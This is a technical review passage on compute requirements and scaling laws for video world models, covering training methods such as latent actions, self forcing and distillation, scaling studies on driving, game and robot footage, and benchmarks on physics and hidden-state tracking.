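Developing new methods requires experiments, which use compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). But about half of the 36 needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight GPUs.

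Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method. That leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed a method still worked in a large model. Finding out which of many candidate methods deserves a large training run may take much more compute than inventing them, because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method whose advantage grows with compute may look unremarkable in a small test and never get a larger one.

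### A comparable estimate for vision

Erdil and Besiroglu applied a similar analysis to programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Between AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, and a large vision transformer, 44% of the improvement came from better methods, 44% from more compute and 12% from more data.

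The table converts the estimates into yearly multipliers. The ranges measure different things and are not directly comparable.

| Study | Basis | Multiplier per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 (exponent gap changed by 25%) |
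| Patel and Han | Small language models, recipes and data of 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95% interval) |

Classifying a photograph is a much narrower task than generating one, and there seems to be no equivalent estimate for image or video generators.

### Three methods that made world models playable

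**Learning actions from unlabelled video.** The first Genie inferred its eight actions with an extra network called a latent action model. During training, an encoder receives the earlier frames and the next one, and summarises the change as one of eight codes. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so they are most useful for what the earlier frames leave open, such as whether the character jumped. In play, the user picks the code. According to Liu and colleagues, a later model, AdaWorld, builds such learned actions into its pretraining so that they carry over to new settings.

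A small amount of labelled video may do the same job. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a model of Minecraft. When a training video has no record of the player's actions, the network receives a learned placeholder instead. Hafner and colleagues report that the model needed only a few labelled recordings to learn the controls and could get most of its knowledge from unlabelled video. Their evidence covers one game, and they present learning from general web video as a future possibility.

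**Training on the model's own rollouts.** A model trained only to continue real footage handles its own flawed frames badly. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a simulator for self-driving cars, addresses this with Self Forcing, a method in which the model generates a whole clip from its own earlier frames during training. The clip soon departs from any real recording, so there is no correct next frame to compare it with. Instead, as *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains, two other networks process a noisy copy of the clip. One has already been trained on real video, and the other is continually trained on the generator's output. The difference between their estimates shows how to change the clip to make it more realistic.

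The main drawback of training a model on its own output, according to the survey *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), is that the model has to generate training clips in sequence, which is slow. The correction also usually stops at the boundary between one stretch of frames and the next, so the model does not learn how an early stretch caused a fault in a later one. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites reports of blurring and color shifts even in models trained this way, so the mismatch between real footage and the model's own output is not the only cause of decay.

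Adding noise to the history frames is a simpler remedy with the same purpose. In a controlled comparison in the Rocket League experiments, it cut the FID by about two-thirds.

Distillation cuts the number of denoising steps a diffusion model needs from many to a few. Ordinary diffusion often takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network for one image, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). At 24 frames a second, a model that draws frames one at a time has about 42 milliseconds for each. If a frame takes 64 passes, each pass has to finish in about 0.65 milliseconds, compared with about 10 milliseconds if it takes four.

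Dreamer 4 uses four steps. Its network takes the step size as an extra input. It learns the smallest steps from real video, then learns to match the result of two smaller steps with one step twice as large. Six doublings reduce 64 steps to one, though in practice two or four steps give better pictures. This method and a more efficient network let Dreamer 4 run in real time on a single graphics processor. OmniDreams uses two steps, which its model learns during the same training on its own rollouts.

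### Why nobody has a multiplier for these methods

None of the three methods seems to have a published compute multiplier, and the usual definition suits them poorly. Distillation adds to the training compute and is not meant to lower the prediction loss, so its multiplier would be below one, even though it cuts the computation per frame to perhaps a sixteenth. Teacher-forced models may be unable to produce a clean picture after five minutes at any size, which would leave no amount of compute to compare with that of rollout training. Latent actions let developers use footage that was useless to them before, and a comparison on equal footage would not measure that benefit.

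In *SolarWM*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one recipe to turn four existing video generators, with 5 billion to 33 billion parameters, into world models. They found that most of the training should go into the first stage, which adapts the generator to camera movements while it still processes all frames of a clip together. The switch to generating frames in order was quick, and the final stage, which trains the model on its own rollouts, took even fewer steps. They report that the finished models ran for minutes to hours after training on five-second clips.

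The methods that turn a video generator into a world model therefore take little compute compared with training the generator. They are also necessary, because the original generators could not respond to a player. Splitting the gain between methods and compute by percentage would not mean much, because each is worth little to a player without the other.

### New ideas or more scale?

The evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Researchers invented the transformer with very little compute, but most of its measured advantage appeared only as compute budgets grew. Reinforcement learning for reasoning worked only once pretrained models could solve some problems unaided, which is why Millidge counts it as partly a data breakthrough. In both cases, the idea produced most of its benefit only after a long period of scaling, so the date of a new method is a poor guide to when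 progress will speed up.

Other ideas matter because they give developers something new to increase. Reasoning models did this for the compute spent on each answer, and mixing speech with text let speech models draw on the far larger compute behind text models. Latent actions do it for unlabelled video. Rollout training does it for the length of the model's own practice. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes a successor to Self Forcing that extends such training to videos of a minute or more, far longer than its teacher model could produce. As with reasoning models, gains can come quickly at first because the new quantity starts small. (Some methods, such as teaching a model the hidden state explicitly, aim at accuracy instead.)

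An experiment like Patel and Han's would show how much newer recipes and newer footage each contribute to world models. Researchers could train models with older and newer recipes on both older and newer footage, at several compute budgets, and score every model on the same long rollouts. Huang and colleagues have promised to release their data, code and trained models, which would remove much of the preparation.

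## What do scaling measurements on world models show?

In the studies that tracked prediction loss, it fell smoothly as world models and the video generators behind them became larger and trained for longer. Several teams have fitted a scaling law to small models and used it to forecast the loss of a larger one, usually to within a few percent. Only one team, working on robots, found signs that the loss was levelling off. But most of the models studied were small, and many did not respond to actions.

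### Driving video, from 1.6 million parameters to 1.1 billion

The most detailed measurements come from valeo.ai, the Paris research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo. *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200 training runs with video diffusion models of 11 sizes. All the models were trained on the same 5,500 hours of video, recorded by cars in 28 countries between June and December 2025.

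Each model receives the first frame of a 2.5-second clip and generates the other frames together. It receives no steering or speed data, so by the definition used here it is a video generator and not yet a world model. The researchers later added control over the car's path to the two largest models. An encoder from Wan 2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba, compresses each clip to about 1/43 as many numbers. Training did not change the encoder. The loss is the average squared error in the predicted direction from noise to the real clip.

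Besnier and colleagues first trained every model size for 10 million clips, then trained each for longer, up to 28 million. For each amount of compute, they took the lowest loss any model reached.

| What increases | Fitted loss | Reducible loss removed by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Model size N, in millions of parameters, at 10 million clips | 0.0595 + 0.1041 N^(-0.21) | 39% |
| Training exposure D, in tens of millions of clips, for the 1.1-billion-parameter model | 0.078 + 0.0050 D^(-0.71) | 81% |
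| Training compute C, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs) | 0.0522 + 0.5955 C^(-0.154) | 30% |

Across the 11 model sizes, the exponent for exposure averaged 0.74 and showed no trend. The exponent for model size was only 0.21, but after 10 million clips, enlarging the 1.1-billion-parameter model should still reduce the loss more than training it for longer. The exponent describes only how fast the reducible loss shrinks, and longer training has little left to remove. The model's loss is just 0.005 above its own limit, and ten times as much training would remove about 0.004 of that. According to the law for model size, a model eight times as large would lower the loss by about 0.008 with the same 10 million clips, for roughly eight times the compute.

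The best way to split a compute budget between model size N and training data D depends on how quickly the loss falls with each. Suppose the loss is L0 + A N^(-a) + B D^(-b), and compute is proportional to N times D. At the best split, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D, so a A N^(-a) = b B D^(-b). Model size should then grow as compute to the power b/(a + b), and the loss above L0 falls as compute to the power -ab/(a + b).

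With a = 0.21 and b = 0.74, the first of these powers is 0.78. Ten times the compute should therefore be used to train a model six times as large on only 1.7 times as many clips. The second power is about 0.165, close to the 0.154 that the researchers fitted to compute directly, so their three laws are roughly consistent.

### Forecasting a 9-billion-parameter model

The researchers then tested the compute law on a model with 9 billion parameters, the largest they could train on a machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. The law predicted a loss of 0.0753 after about 10 million clips. The model reached 0.0781 after 12 million.

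That error is 3.6% of the loss, but most of the loss would have remained even if the prediction had been right. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached a loss of 0.0828 after 10 million clips. The law predicted that the larger model would lower this by 0.0075. The actual reduction was 0.0047, about 63% of the prediction, with slightly more training than planned.

Besnier and colleagues attribute the gap to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. They had to cut it to a tenth partway through because training became unstable, whereas the law assumes the recipe that worked for smaller models. Their explanation is plausible, but a single run is not enough to tell whether the learning rate was poor or the curve flattens sooner than the law predicts, and they trained no models between 1.1 billion and 9 billion parameters.

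They also fitted a curve to the large model's own training and found that it would approach 0.0748 with unlimited training. They count this as independent confirmation of the forecast, 0.0753, because the two values are within 1% of each other. It is weak confirmation, because the forecast was for 10 million clips and the fitted curve reaches 0.0753 only at about 160 million.

Picture quality mostly improved as the loss fell. The table gives the FID for single frames and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a similar comparison for whole clips. Lower is better for both.

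| Parameters | Loss after 10 million clips | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.1153 | 26.9 | 176.0 |
| 135 million | 0.0967 | 10.7 | 68.4 |
| 447 million | 0.0886 | 8.7 | 48.1 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.0828 | 5.6 | 33.9 |
| 9 billion | 0.0781 (12 million clips) | 4.9 | 37.2 |

The FVD got slightly worse at the last step, although a version based on a different video network improved. After the two largest models were fine-tuned to follow a given path, the car in the generated clips strayed from it by an average of 3.92 meters with the smaller model and 3.84 meters with the larger. Their fine-tuning schedules differed, so this is only a hint that a lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model much easier to steer.

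### Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55

Training exposure counts repeats, so the exposure law does not show whether a model needs new footage or just more passes over the same footage. To find out, Besnier and colleagues held exposure at 12.5 million clips and drew them from progressively smaller pools. With all 5,500 hours of footage, a 135-million-parameter model trained on each clip about twice and reached a loss of 0.0939. With 55 hours, it trained on each clip close to 200 times and reached 0.0980. The loss rose sharply only at 5.5 hours, with nearly 2,000 repeats.

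Discarding 99% of the footage therefore raised the loss by 0.0041. Halving the model would have raised it more, since the next size up, with 296 million parameters, has a loss 0.0058 lower after 10 million clips. The researchers suspect that repetition does so little harm because diffusion training mixes a clip with new random noise each time it is used, so the model faces a slightly different problem. A model that predicts tokens is trained on the same correct answers every time the data is repeated.

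The test does not show that 55 hours of footage is enough for a world model. It used one mid-sized model, and Besnier and colleagues expect new footage to matter again for larger models that train for longer. The clips last only 2.5 seconds. The system also learned from more than those 55 hours, because its frozen encoder had already been trained to compress video on other footage. The loss is an average over clips from the same mix of countries as the training set, so it would barely rise if the model had never seen something rare, such as a level crossing.

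The models in this test also received no actions, so the test can't show whether extra footage improves control, as it did in the Rocket League experiments. The loss of 0.0939 with all the footage is about 0.002 below the same model's fitted training curve at that exposure, so details of the set-up can apparently change the loss by half as much as the hundredfold cut in footage did.

### Earlier work on driving and games

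The British self-driving company Wayve made a forecast of this kind as early as 2023, for a model that does respond to actions. In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) turned 4,700 hours of London driving into tokens, 576 per frame, and trained a transformer to predict them from the earlier frames, the car's speed and the curvature of its path. They fitted a power law to models of 0.65 million to 650 million parameters, none of which used more than a twentieth of the final run's compute. The law predicted the loss of the final 6.5-billion-parameter model "with high accuracy", though they show this in a plot and give no figure for the error. They concluded that more data and compute would bring substantial gains.

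The results for the first Genie show a scaling trend but include no fitted scaling law. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained seven sizes of its frame predictor, from 41 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the loss fell with every increase. Larger batches also lowered the loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model, but the number of steps stayed the same, so larger batches meant more data and compute as well. They then trained a version with 10.1 billion parameters, but without a fitted curve they had no forecast to check it against. The seven smaller models all saw the same 750 billion tokens, so the runs cannot show how to balance model size and data.

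"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" reports that the choice of footage could matter more than the amount. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos and used the ratings to train a filter, which kept 6.8 million of the 55 million clips they had collected. A 580-million-parameter model trained on the filtered clips had a Fréchet video distance (FVD, where lower is better) of 54.8, compared with 61.4 for the same model trained on all of them.

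### How frame compression changes the best model size

At the end of 2024, Microsoft researchers published the first full set of scaling laws for models that take actions. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid et al., 2024) used 8.6 years of recorded play from Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four combat game. The recordings included the picture and the controller inputs, and there were enough of them that no model had to train on the same data twice.

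One set of models was trained on frames compressed to 256 tokens each, and another on frames compressed to 540. With 256 tokens, the best model size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.49, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for text. With 540 tokens, the power was 0.62, so ten times the compute should go into a model 4.2 times as large and 2.3 times as much data.

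In the less compressed version, each token covers less of the picture and is easier to predict. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain the shift by itself, since an easier task should need both a smaller model and less data, and it isn't obvious which should shrink more. They found the same pattern in robot recordings and text. In recordings of a robot arm, the power rose as they went from 16 tokens per frame to 256. In text, it was 0.44 with ordinary tokens and 0.66 with single letters. Henighan and colleagues had reported in 2020 that compression made no difference, but they used an older method of finding the best model size.

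The best model size also depends on what the model predicts. When the same kind of network, with the same 540 tokens per frame, predicted the player's next action instead of the next picture, the best size grew only as compute to the power 0.32. At 10^19 operations, the best action predictor had 11 million parameters and the best world model had 110 million.

To test the extrapolation, the researchers trained an 894-million-parameter world model with ten times the compute of the runs they had fitted. At the point in training where the loss came closest to the extrapolated curve, the model's size and the amount of data were close to the predicted optimum. This test is less demanding than valeo.ai's because the researchers chose that point after seeing the result. The model also ended up slightly worse than predicted, and like valeo.ai's team, they suspected the learning rate.

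### Video generators and tuning

Researchers at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video generator, found that video diffusion models are unusually sensitive to learning rate and batch size (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*). They trained models of four sizes, from 17 million to 260 million parameters, on 17-frame web clips at 256 by 256 pixels. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size, and they fitted formulas for these too.

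Their law then predicted the total loss of a 1.07-billion-parameter model to within 0.03%, and that of a 720-million-parameter model with much more training to within 0.15%. When the team repeated the exercise with single images, the model did better than predicted, with a loss of 0.6340 instead of 0.6414. The error was 1.2% of the total loss but about a third of the predicted reducible part.

Tuning also changed the estimate of the best model size. With well-tuned learning rates and batch sizes, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.41. Using the same learning rate and batch size for every run gave an exponent of 0.52, which would have led the team to build models that were much too big at large compute budgets.

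An earlier driving model from Valeo.ai predicts tokens instead of using diffusion. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a scaling law for it with five constants. Although the law was fitted to only three checkpoints from each of two models, it predicted the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model to within 0.06%. The developers concluded that their 1,700 hours of video were too few and that more data would help a great deal, which seems to contradict Valeo.ai's later result. But they counted the clips the model trained on without separating new clips from repeats, so further training on the same 1,700 hours might have produced much of the improvement they expected from more data.

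### Why the exponents differ

The table compares what each study implies about how to spend ten times as much compute. The valeo.ai figure comes from the calculation above, and the VaViM figure from its developers' formula for balancing clips and parameters.

| Study | What the model predicts | Power of compute for the best model size | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
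| Yin and colleagues | Short web videos | 0.41 | 2.6 times |
| Pearce and colleagues, 256 tokens | Game frames, given actions | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text | About 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| *VaViM and VaVAM* | Driving video | 0.51 | 3.2 times |
| Pearce and colleagues, 540 tokens | Game frames, given actions | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Besnier and colleagues | Driving video | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

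Two other results fall inside this range. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Adobe, reports powers of 0.53 to 0.56 for video and 0.48 to 0.52 for images, using one family of models and three fitting methods. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives 0.63 for a model that predicts the paths of vehicles and other road users instead of pictures.

Some of the spread in exponents is real, since Pearce and colleagues shifted the exponent by 0.13 by changing only the compression. But the Kuaishou team shifted it by 0.11 by changing the learning rate and batch size, which have nothing to do with the data. The fitting method matters just as much. For their 540-token models, Pearce and colleagues got 0.62 by looking at the best models directly and 0.78 by fitting a formula to all the training curves. The valeo.ai figure of 0.78 also comes from fitted formulas.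 Differences of about 0.1 between studies are therefore weak evidence that games, roads and web video scale differently.

The exponents for training exposure are harder to reconcile. Besnier and colleagues found 0.74, whereas the other two video studies that report one found 0.28 and 0.29. The Kuaishou models also used diffusion, so diffusion cannot fully explain the difference. But they started from the weights of a trained image generator, which Besnier and colleagues think may have distorted the result. Nobody seems to have trained both kinds of model on the same footage, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

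### A curve that bends

All of these laws assume that the exponent stays the same at every scale. In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta found a case in which it did not. For *RoboJEPA*, they trained models on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, using up to 9.5 × 10^22 operations. RoboJEPA predicts an internal summary of the next frame rather than the frame itself, so it isn't a generative world model in the sense used here. But it does take actions as input, and the researchers scored it on nine-step rollouts, where its own errors can build up. The other studies measured the loss on real footage, with or without added noise.

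The team fitted several formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters and tried them on models with 4 billion and 8 billion. The best was a power law whose exponent itself changes with compute:

L(C) = L0 + A C^(a − g ln C)

On recordings from a real robot, the curved scaling law's predictions of the larger models' errors were off by an average of 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary power law. On simulated kitchens, the curved law was off by 0.0014 and the ordinary law by 0.0037. The ordinary law predicted too much improvement. It put the irreducible loss for the kitchens at 0.075, while the curved law put it at 0.171. If the curved law is right, the largest models are already close to that limit.

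Zholus and colleagues attribute this to training for several passes over a fixed collection of data, and they think progress will need more varied recordings as well as larger models. Training on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones in the last phase lowered both the error and the fitted floor. The floor therefore came partly from the training method, though a developer who saw only the first curve might have taken it for a limit of the approach.

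The large model in the valeo.ai forecast also did worse than an ordinary power law predicted, but one run is not enough to tell whether its curve bends too. In any case, a lower loss may not matter much if it doesn't make the model better at what people want to use it for. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), for example, more training data improved predictions but had no clear effect on a robot's planning.

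### How far below commercial systems

Valeo.ai's largest run used about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. GAIA-1 used about 8 × 10^21, by the same kind of estimate. In early 2024, the first Genie used 6.6 × 10^22, almost 40 times as much as the valeo.ai model, to generate frames of 160 by 90 pixels. Even RoboJEPA, the largest run of all, used only about an eighth as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 text model.

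Developers of commercial systems have published no comparable curves, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Meta trained Movie Gen, a 30-billion-parameter video generator from 2024, on 6,144 H100 processors, according to Yin and colleagues. Google has released no scaling curve for Genie 3 or Genie 4. Wayve shared its curve in 2023, but according to Zholus and colleagues, it has kept the technical details of its models private since GAIA-2. If Genie 4 took at least as much compute as the first Genie, applying valeo.ai's law to it means extrapolating to more than 35 times the compute of a run that had already fallen short of the forecast.

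## Does lower prediction loss make a world model more accurate?

A model's output usually becomes more accurate as its loss falls during training. But when two models are compared, the one with the lower loss can be much less accurate. In one study of Rubik's Cube videos, a model with about a billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 70 million, but it generated fully correct frames less than a tenth as often.

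The loss is an average over the whole video, and most of a video is easy to predict, so a low loss can hide failures. *ScratchWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on small animated programs, gives an extreme example. One program's state has 496 values, and a single step changes six of them. A predictor that copies the old state gets 98.8% of the values right but none of the six new ones. Likewise, drawing walls and sky more precisely lowers a game model's loss, even if the model is wrong about whether a door is locked.

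Hidden state adds to the problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that different states of the world can produce identical pictures. While a monster is hidden behind a closed door, the loss is the same whether or not the model has kept track of it, and a mistake raises the loss only in the few frames after the door opens. *From Pixels to States*, a survey of game world models by Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a blow that either kills or wounds an enemy, depending on the enemy's remaining health.

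### Nine turns of a Rubik's Cube

In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which a program can check every answer. Each video starts with a solved 2×2×2 cube, which has 24 colored stickers, and shows nine turns. A fixed camera shows three faces, or 12 stickers. The model receives the first image and the list of turns, and generates the rest of the video. A turn can move a sticker out of view, and a later turn can bring it back in a different place. The starting colors and the turns determine every later color.

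The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to about a billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos each, without repeating any. They measured loss on held-out videos, giving the model real earlier frames as input. They measured frame accuracy on rollouts, counting one frame after each turn, as the share of frames in which all 12 visible stickers have the right color. The figures below are for models that generate frames in order, as a world model does. Versions that generated the whole video at once did worse.

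After training on 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but its frame accuracy was 3.67%, against 41.00% for the smaller model. The gap was wider when both models had used the same compute, about 0.1 petaflop-days (PF-days), with the smaller model at 44.6% and the larger one at 0.3%. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, or 10^15 operations a second for a day. The larger model needed much more training to overtake the smaller one, and reached 83.7% at 3.14 PF-days, which is roughly 150 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor under Guo and colleagues' assumptions.

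Tuning may explain some of this reversal. Every model used the same learning rate and batch size, which the team had chosen by testing a model with 35 million parameters. The Kuaishou researchers had found video diffusion models unusually sensitive to both settings, so the largest model might have learned the colors sooner with settings tuned for it. Even so, anyone choosing by loss after 1.5 million videos would have chosen the wrong model.

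A 270-million-parameter model drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days of compute, long before it could draw one accurately. In the paper's example of a cube turned four times, the model first got all 12 stickers right at 0.57 PF-days, about 17 times as much compute.

### Why the colors are hard

A model can turn a cube's face correctly but still get the colors wrong. Guo and colleagues checked the motion separately from the colors in a model with 274 million parameters. On the ninth turn, the model rotated the correct face in the correct way 80.6% of the time, but it got all the visible colors right only 0.3% of the time.

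Errors that build up during a rollout explain part of this. To find out how much, the researchers gave the models real footage up to just before a turn and let them generate only that turn. The table shows the results after 5 million training videos.

| Parameters | Frame accuracy, all nine turns | Ninth turn, own rollout | Ninth turn, after real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 33.9% | 0% | 5% |
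| 30 million | 42.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 70 million | 52.6% | 0% | 22% |
| 120 million | 48.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 270 million | 63.6% | 3% | 38% |
| 550 million | 64.6% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 71.0% | 10% | 45% |

Giving the largest model real footage of the eight earlier turns raised its score on the ninth from 10% to 45%. It still failed more than half the time, so better training on its own rollouts could not have fixed every failure. The model also had to work out from those eight turns which colors were on the hidden side.

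When every frame showed all six faces, the average frame accuracy of a 270-million-parameter model rose from 34.7% to 93.4%, and its accuracy on the ninth turn rose from 1% to 88%. The comparison is imperfect because the model also had to generate different images. But it suggests that the model had learned how a turn moves visible stickers, and that its main difficulty was keeping track of hidden ones.

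The rules themselves are easy to learn. The team trained two networks with just 2.8 million parameters to predict the visible sticker colors as a list, without any video. The better one got all 12 colors right after 20 turns in 99.86% of tests. Its training took about 0.0004 PF-days, less than a seven-thousandth of the compute it took the billion-parameter video model to reach 83.7%.

### A small model with labels against a large one without

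Guo and colleagues then combined the two approaches. This comparison bears most directly on whether new ideas or more scale will improve world models. A 20-million-parameter video model predicted the colors of all 24 stickers before drawing each compressed frame. The simulator supplied the correct colors during training. After training, the model had to rely on its own predictions when drawing each frame.

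| Model | Training compute | Frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters, trained to predict sticker colors too | 0.0445 PF-days | 67.3% |
| 550 million parameters, video only | 1.33 PF-days | 67.1% |

The larger model needed about 30 times the compute to reach the same accuracy. This is a compute multiplier based on accuracy rather than loss. Without the color predictions, the small model reached 31.1% on the same 3 million videos.

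The labels gave the small model information that the video-only models never received, since no frame shows all 24 stickers. Someone also had to choose sticker colors as the thing to label. Guo and colleagues warn that such a hand-made description may not carry over to other settings, and an equivalent list for a busy street is hard to imagine. They didn't train a large model with labels, so the multiplier could shrink or grow with scale. The video-only models improved without labels, and developers can repeat that with almost any footage.

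### Do larger video models learn physics?

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws, using simulated balls that move at constant speed, collide or fly through the air. The models predicted the motion almost perfectly when the balls' speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos. They failed outside that range, and neither larger models nor more data fixed this. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule.

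Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When Kang and colleagues raised the number of combinations in the training videos from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal results fell from 67% to 10%. This change made the training data more varied, and adding more footage of the same kind might not have helped.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) cites that work and reports a similar limit. The suite contains more than a million short videos of puzzles, such as finding a key in a maze and taking it to the door of the same color. Alibaba's video generator Wan2.2 scored 0.371 without training on these videos, 0.623 after training on 100,000 of them, and 0.689 after 200,000. The score then stayed flat, with 0.685 at 500,000. People scored 0.974.

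The makers attribute the flat stretch to fundamental limits in how current video generators work, but their experiment can't establish that. They never changed the size of the model, and they trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole network. The extra videos were also new examples of the same 100 kinds of puzzle, so the flat stretch shows only that more training on those puzzles stopped helping.

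The gains didn't carry over to a harder test of physics. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. In one image, a box rests a few millimeters short of the point where it would tip off a table, and in the other, it rests a few millimeters past that point. A model solves a pair if its videos show the correct outcome for both images. The version of Wan2.2 trained on half a million puzzle videos solved 14.0% of the pairs, the same as the original model.

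The best of 11 models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs. Random guessing would solve 25%, but the models usually failed by showing the same outcome for both images, which never solves a pair. On simulated scenes, they did this in 89% of the pairs that the judges could read clearly. Size made little difference in Nvidia's Cosmos 3 family, where the larger model solved 13.7% and the smaller one 10.7%, a gap of nine pairs.

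Everything relevant was visible in these images. A vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, solved 87.3% of the pairs based on real-world scenes, while the best video model solved 31.3%. When Luo and colleagues also gave the video models the correct outcome in the prompt, Gemini Omni Flash solved 73.7% of all pairs, though its videos had to satisfy only one automatic judge instead of two. Most of its earlier errors therefore came from predicting the wrong outcome, and fewer came from failing to depict the right one.

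This fault matters in practice for robots. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives world models a real robot's starting position and movements. In one case the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated gripper lifted it. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. O'Shei blames training footage in which grasps mostly succeed. If that is right, recordings of failures might help more than a larger model would.

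### What happens out of view

Other researchers test whether events in a model's world continue while they are out of view. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) turn the camera away from water being poured or ice melting, or block the view, and check whether the process has advanced when it reappears. They found that current models have trouble separating what happens from what is visible. In *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, Ma (2026) uses 360-degree recordings, which show where an object actually went after it left the frame. The models' consistency dropped significantly once objects were out of view.

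In *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?*, Joonghyuk Shin and colleagues (2026) use a shell game to study the same problem. The model has to follow an object under moving cups. According to Guo and colleagues, the study focuses on games longer than those in training and on the mechanisms that let a model update its state.

A similar failure appears over hours of play. *PokéWorld* (Hwang, Shin and Park, 2026) tested models of Pokémon Emerald, a role-playing game in which a choice at the start can affect a scene much later. Models trained in the standard way failed at this kind of long-range game logic, such as recalling which Pokémon the player had first chosen.

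Some of these benchmarks may be too lenient. *World Observer* (2026) criticizes several of them for using a vision-language model to judge whether an object looks natural when it comes back into view. An object can look natural even if it is in the wrong place.

### Remembering past views

The most direct remedy is a better memory of earlier frames. The method in *WorldTrace* (2026) keeps some past observations intact and merges others into summaries. It improved recall of earlier views by 32.6% over a plain sliding window that used the same amount of memory, without retraining the video model.

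Stored views work well for places that stay the same, but they go out of date when a place changes. Li and colleagues describe a player who destroys a building and walks away. When the player returns, a model that retrieves its old view of the building may show it intact.

A robot experiment in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) shows the same weakness. A person covers a block with a cup and then swaps two cups. When robots that relied on stored history failed, they always lifted the cup at the block's original location. The alternative, a recurrent state, is a fixed-size internal record that the network updates with each new observation. It kept information about how the cups had moved and in what order.

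Better recall also seems insufficient for predicting changes that happen off screen. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* reports that, across 23 model entries, consistency in visible footage is only loosely related to correctness when the camera returns. Giving a model more of the scene it had already seen mostly helped it reproduce that scene and did little to help it show what had changed out of view.

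Hwang and colleagues propose training a model to update its internal state. The model carries that state through whole playthroughs and practises continuing from two different histories that require different outcomes, so ignoring the history leads to errors. World Observer instead generates a panoramic video alongside the player's view, so that events outside the frame keep developing. This presumably requires computing a lot of scenery that the player never sees.

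### Letting a program keep the state

An ordinary game engine separates the state from the picture. Li and colleagues describe what happens when a player attacks in Black Myth: Wukong. The engine checks the character's stamina and the boss's position, applies the combat rules, updates its records, and only then draws the result. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that keep this separation but use a video model to draw the picture. In these systems, a game engine or a program written by a coding agent keeps track of the state.

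*StateCraft* (2026) gives some evidence for a related design, in which a language model updates the state. The paper is mostly about software interfaces, but one experiment used simulated houses where a switch controls the light in a room the camera can't see. A video model that was given the state of the light scored 0.864 on drawing the room correctly lit or dark, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A separately trained model without that information scored 0.542. Because the experiment supplied the state, it tested only whether the video model could draw the room correctly once no part of the system had to work the state out.

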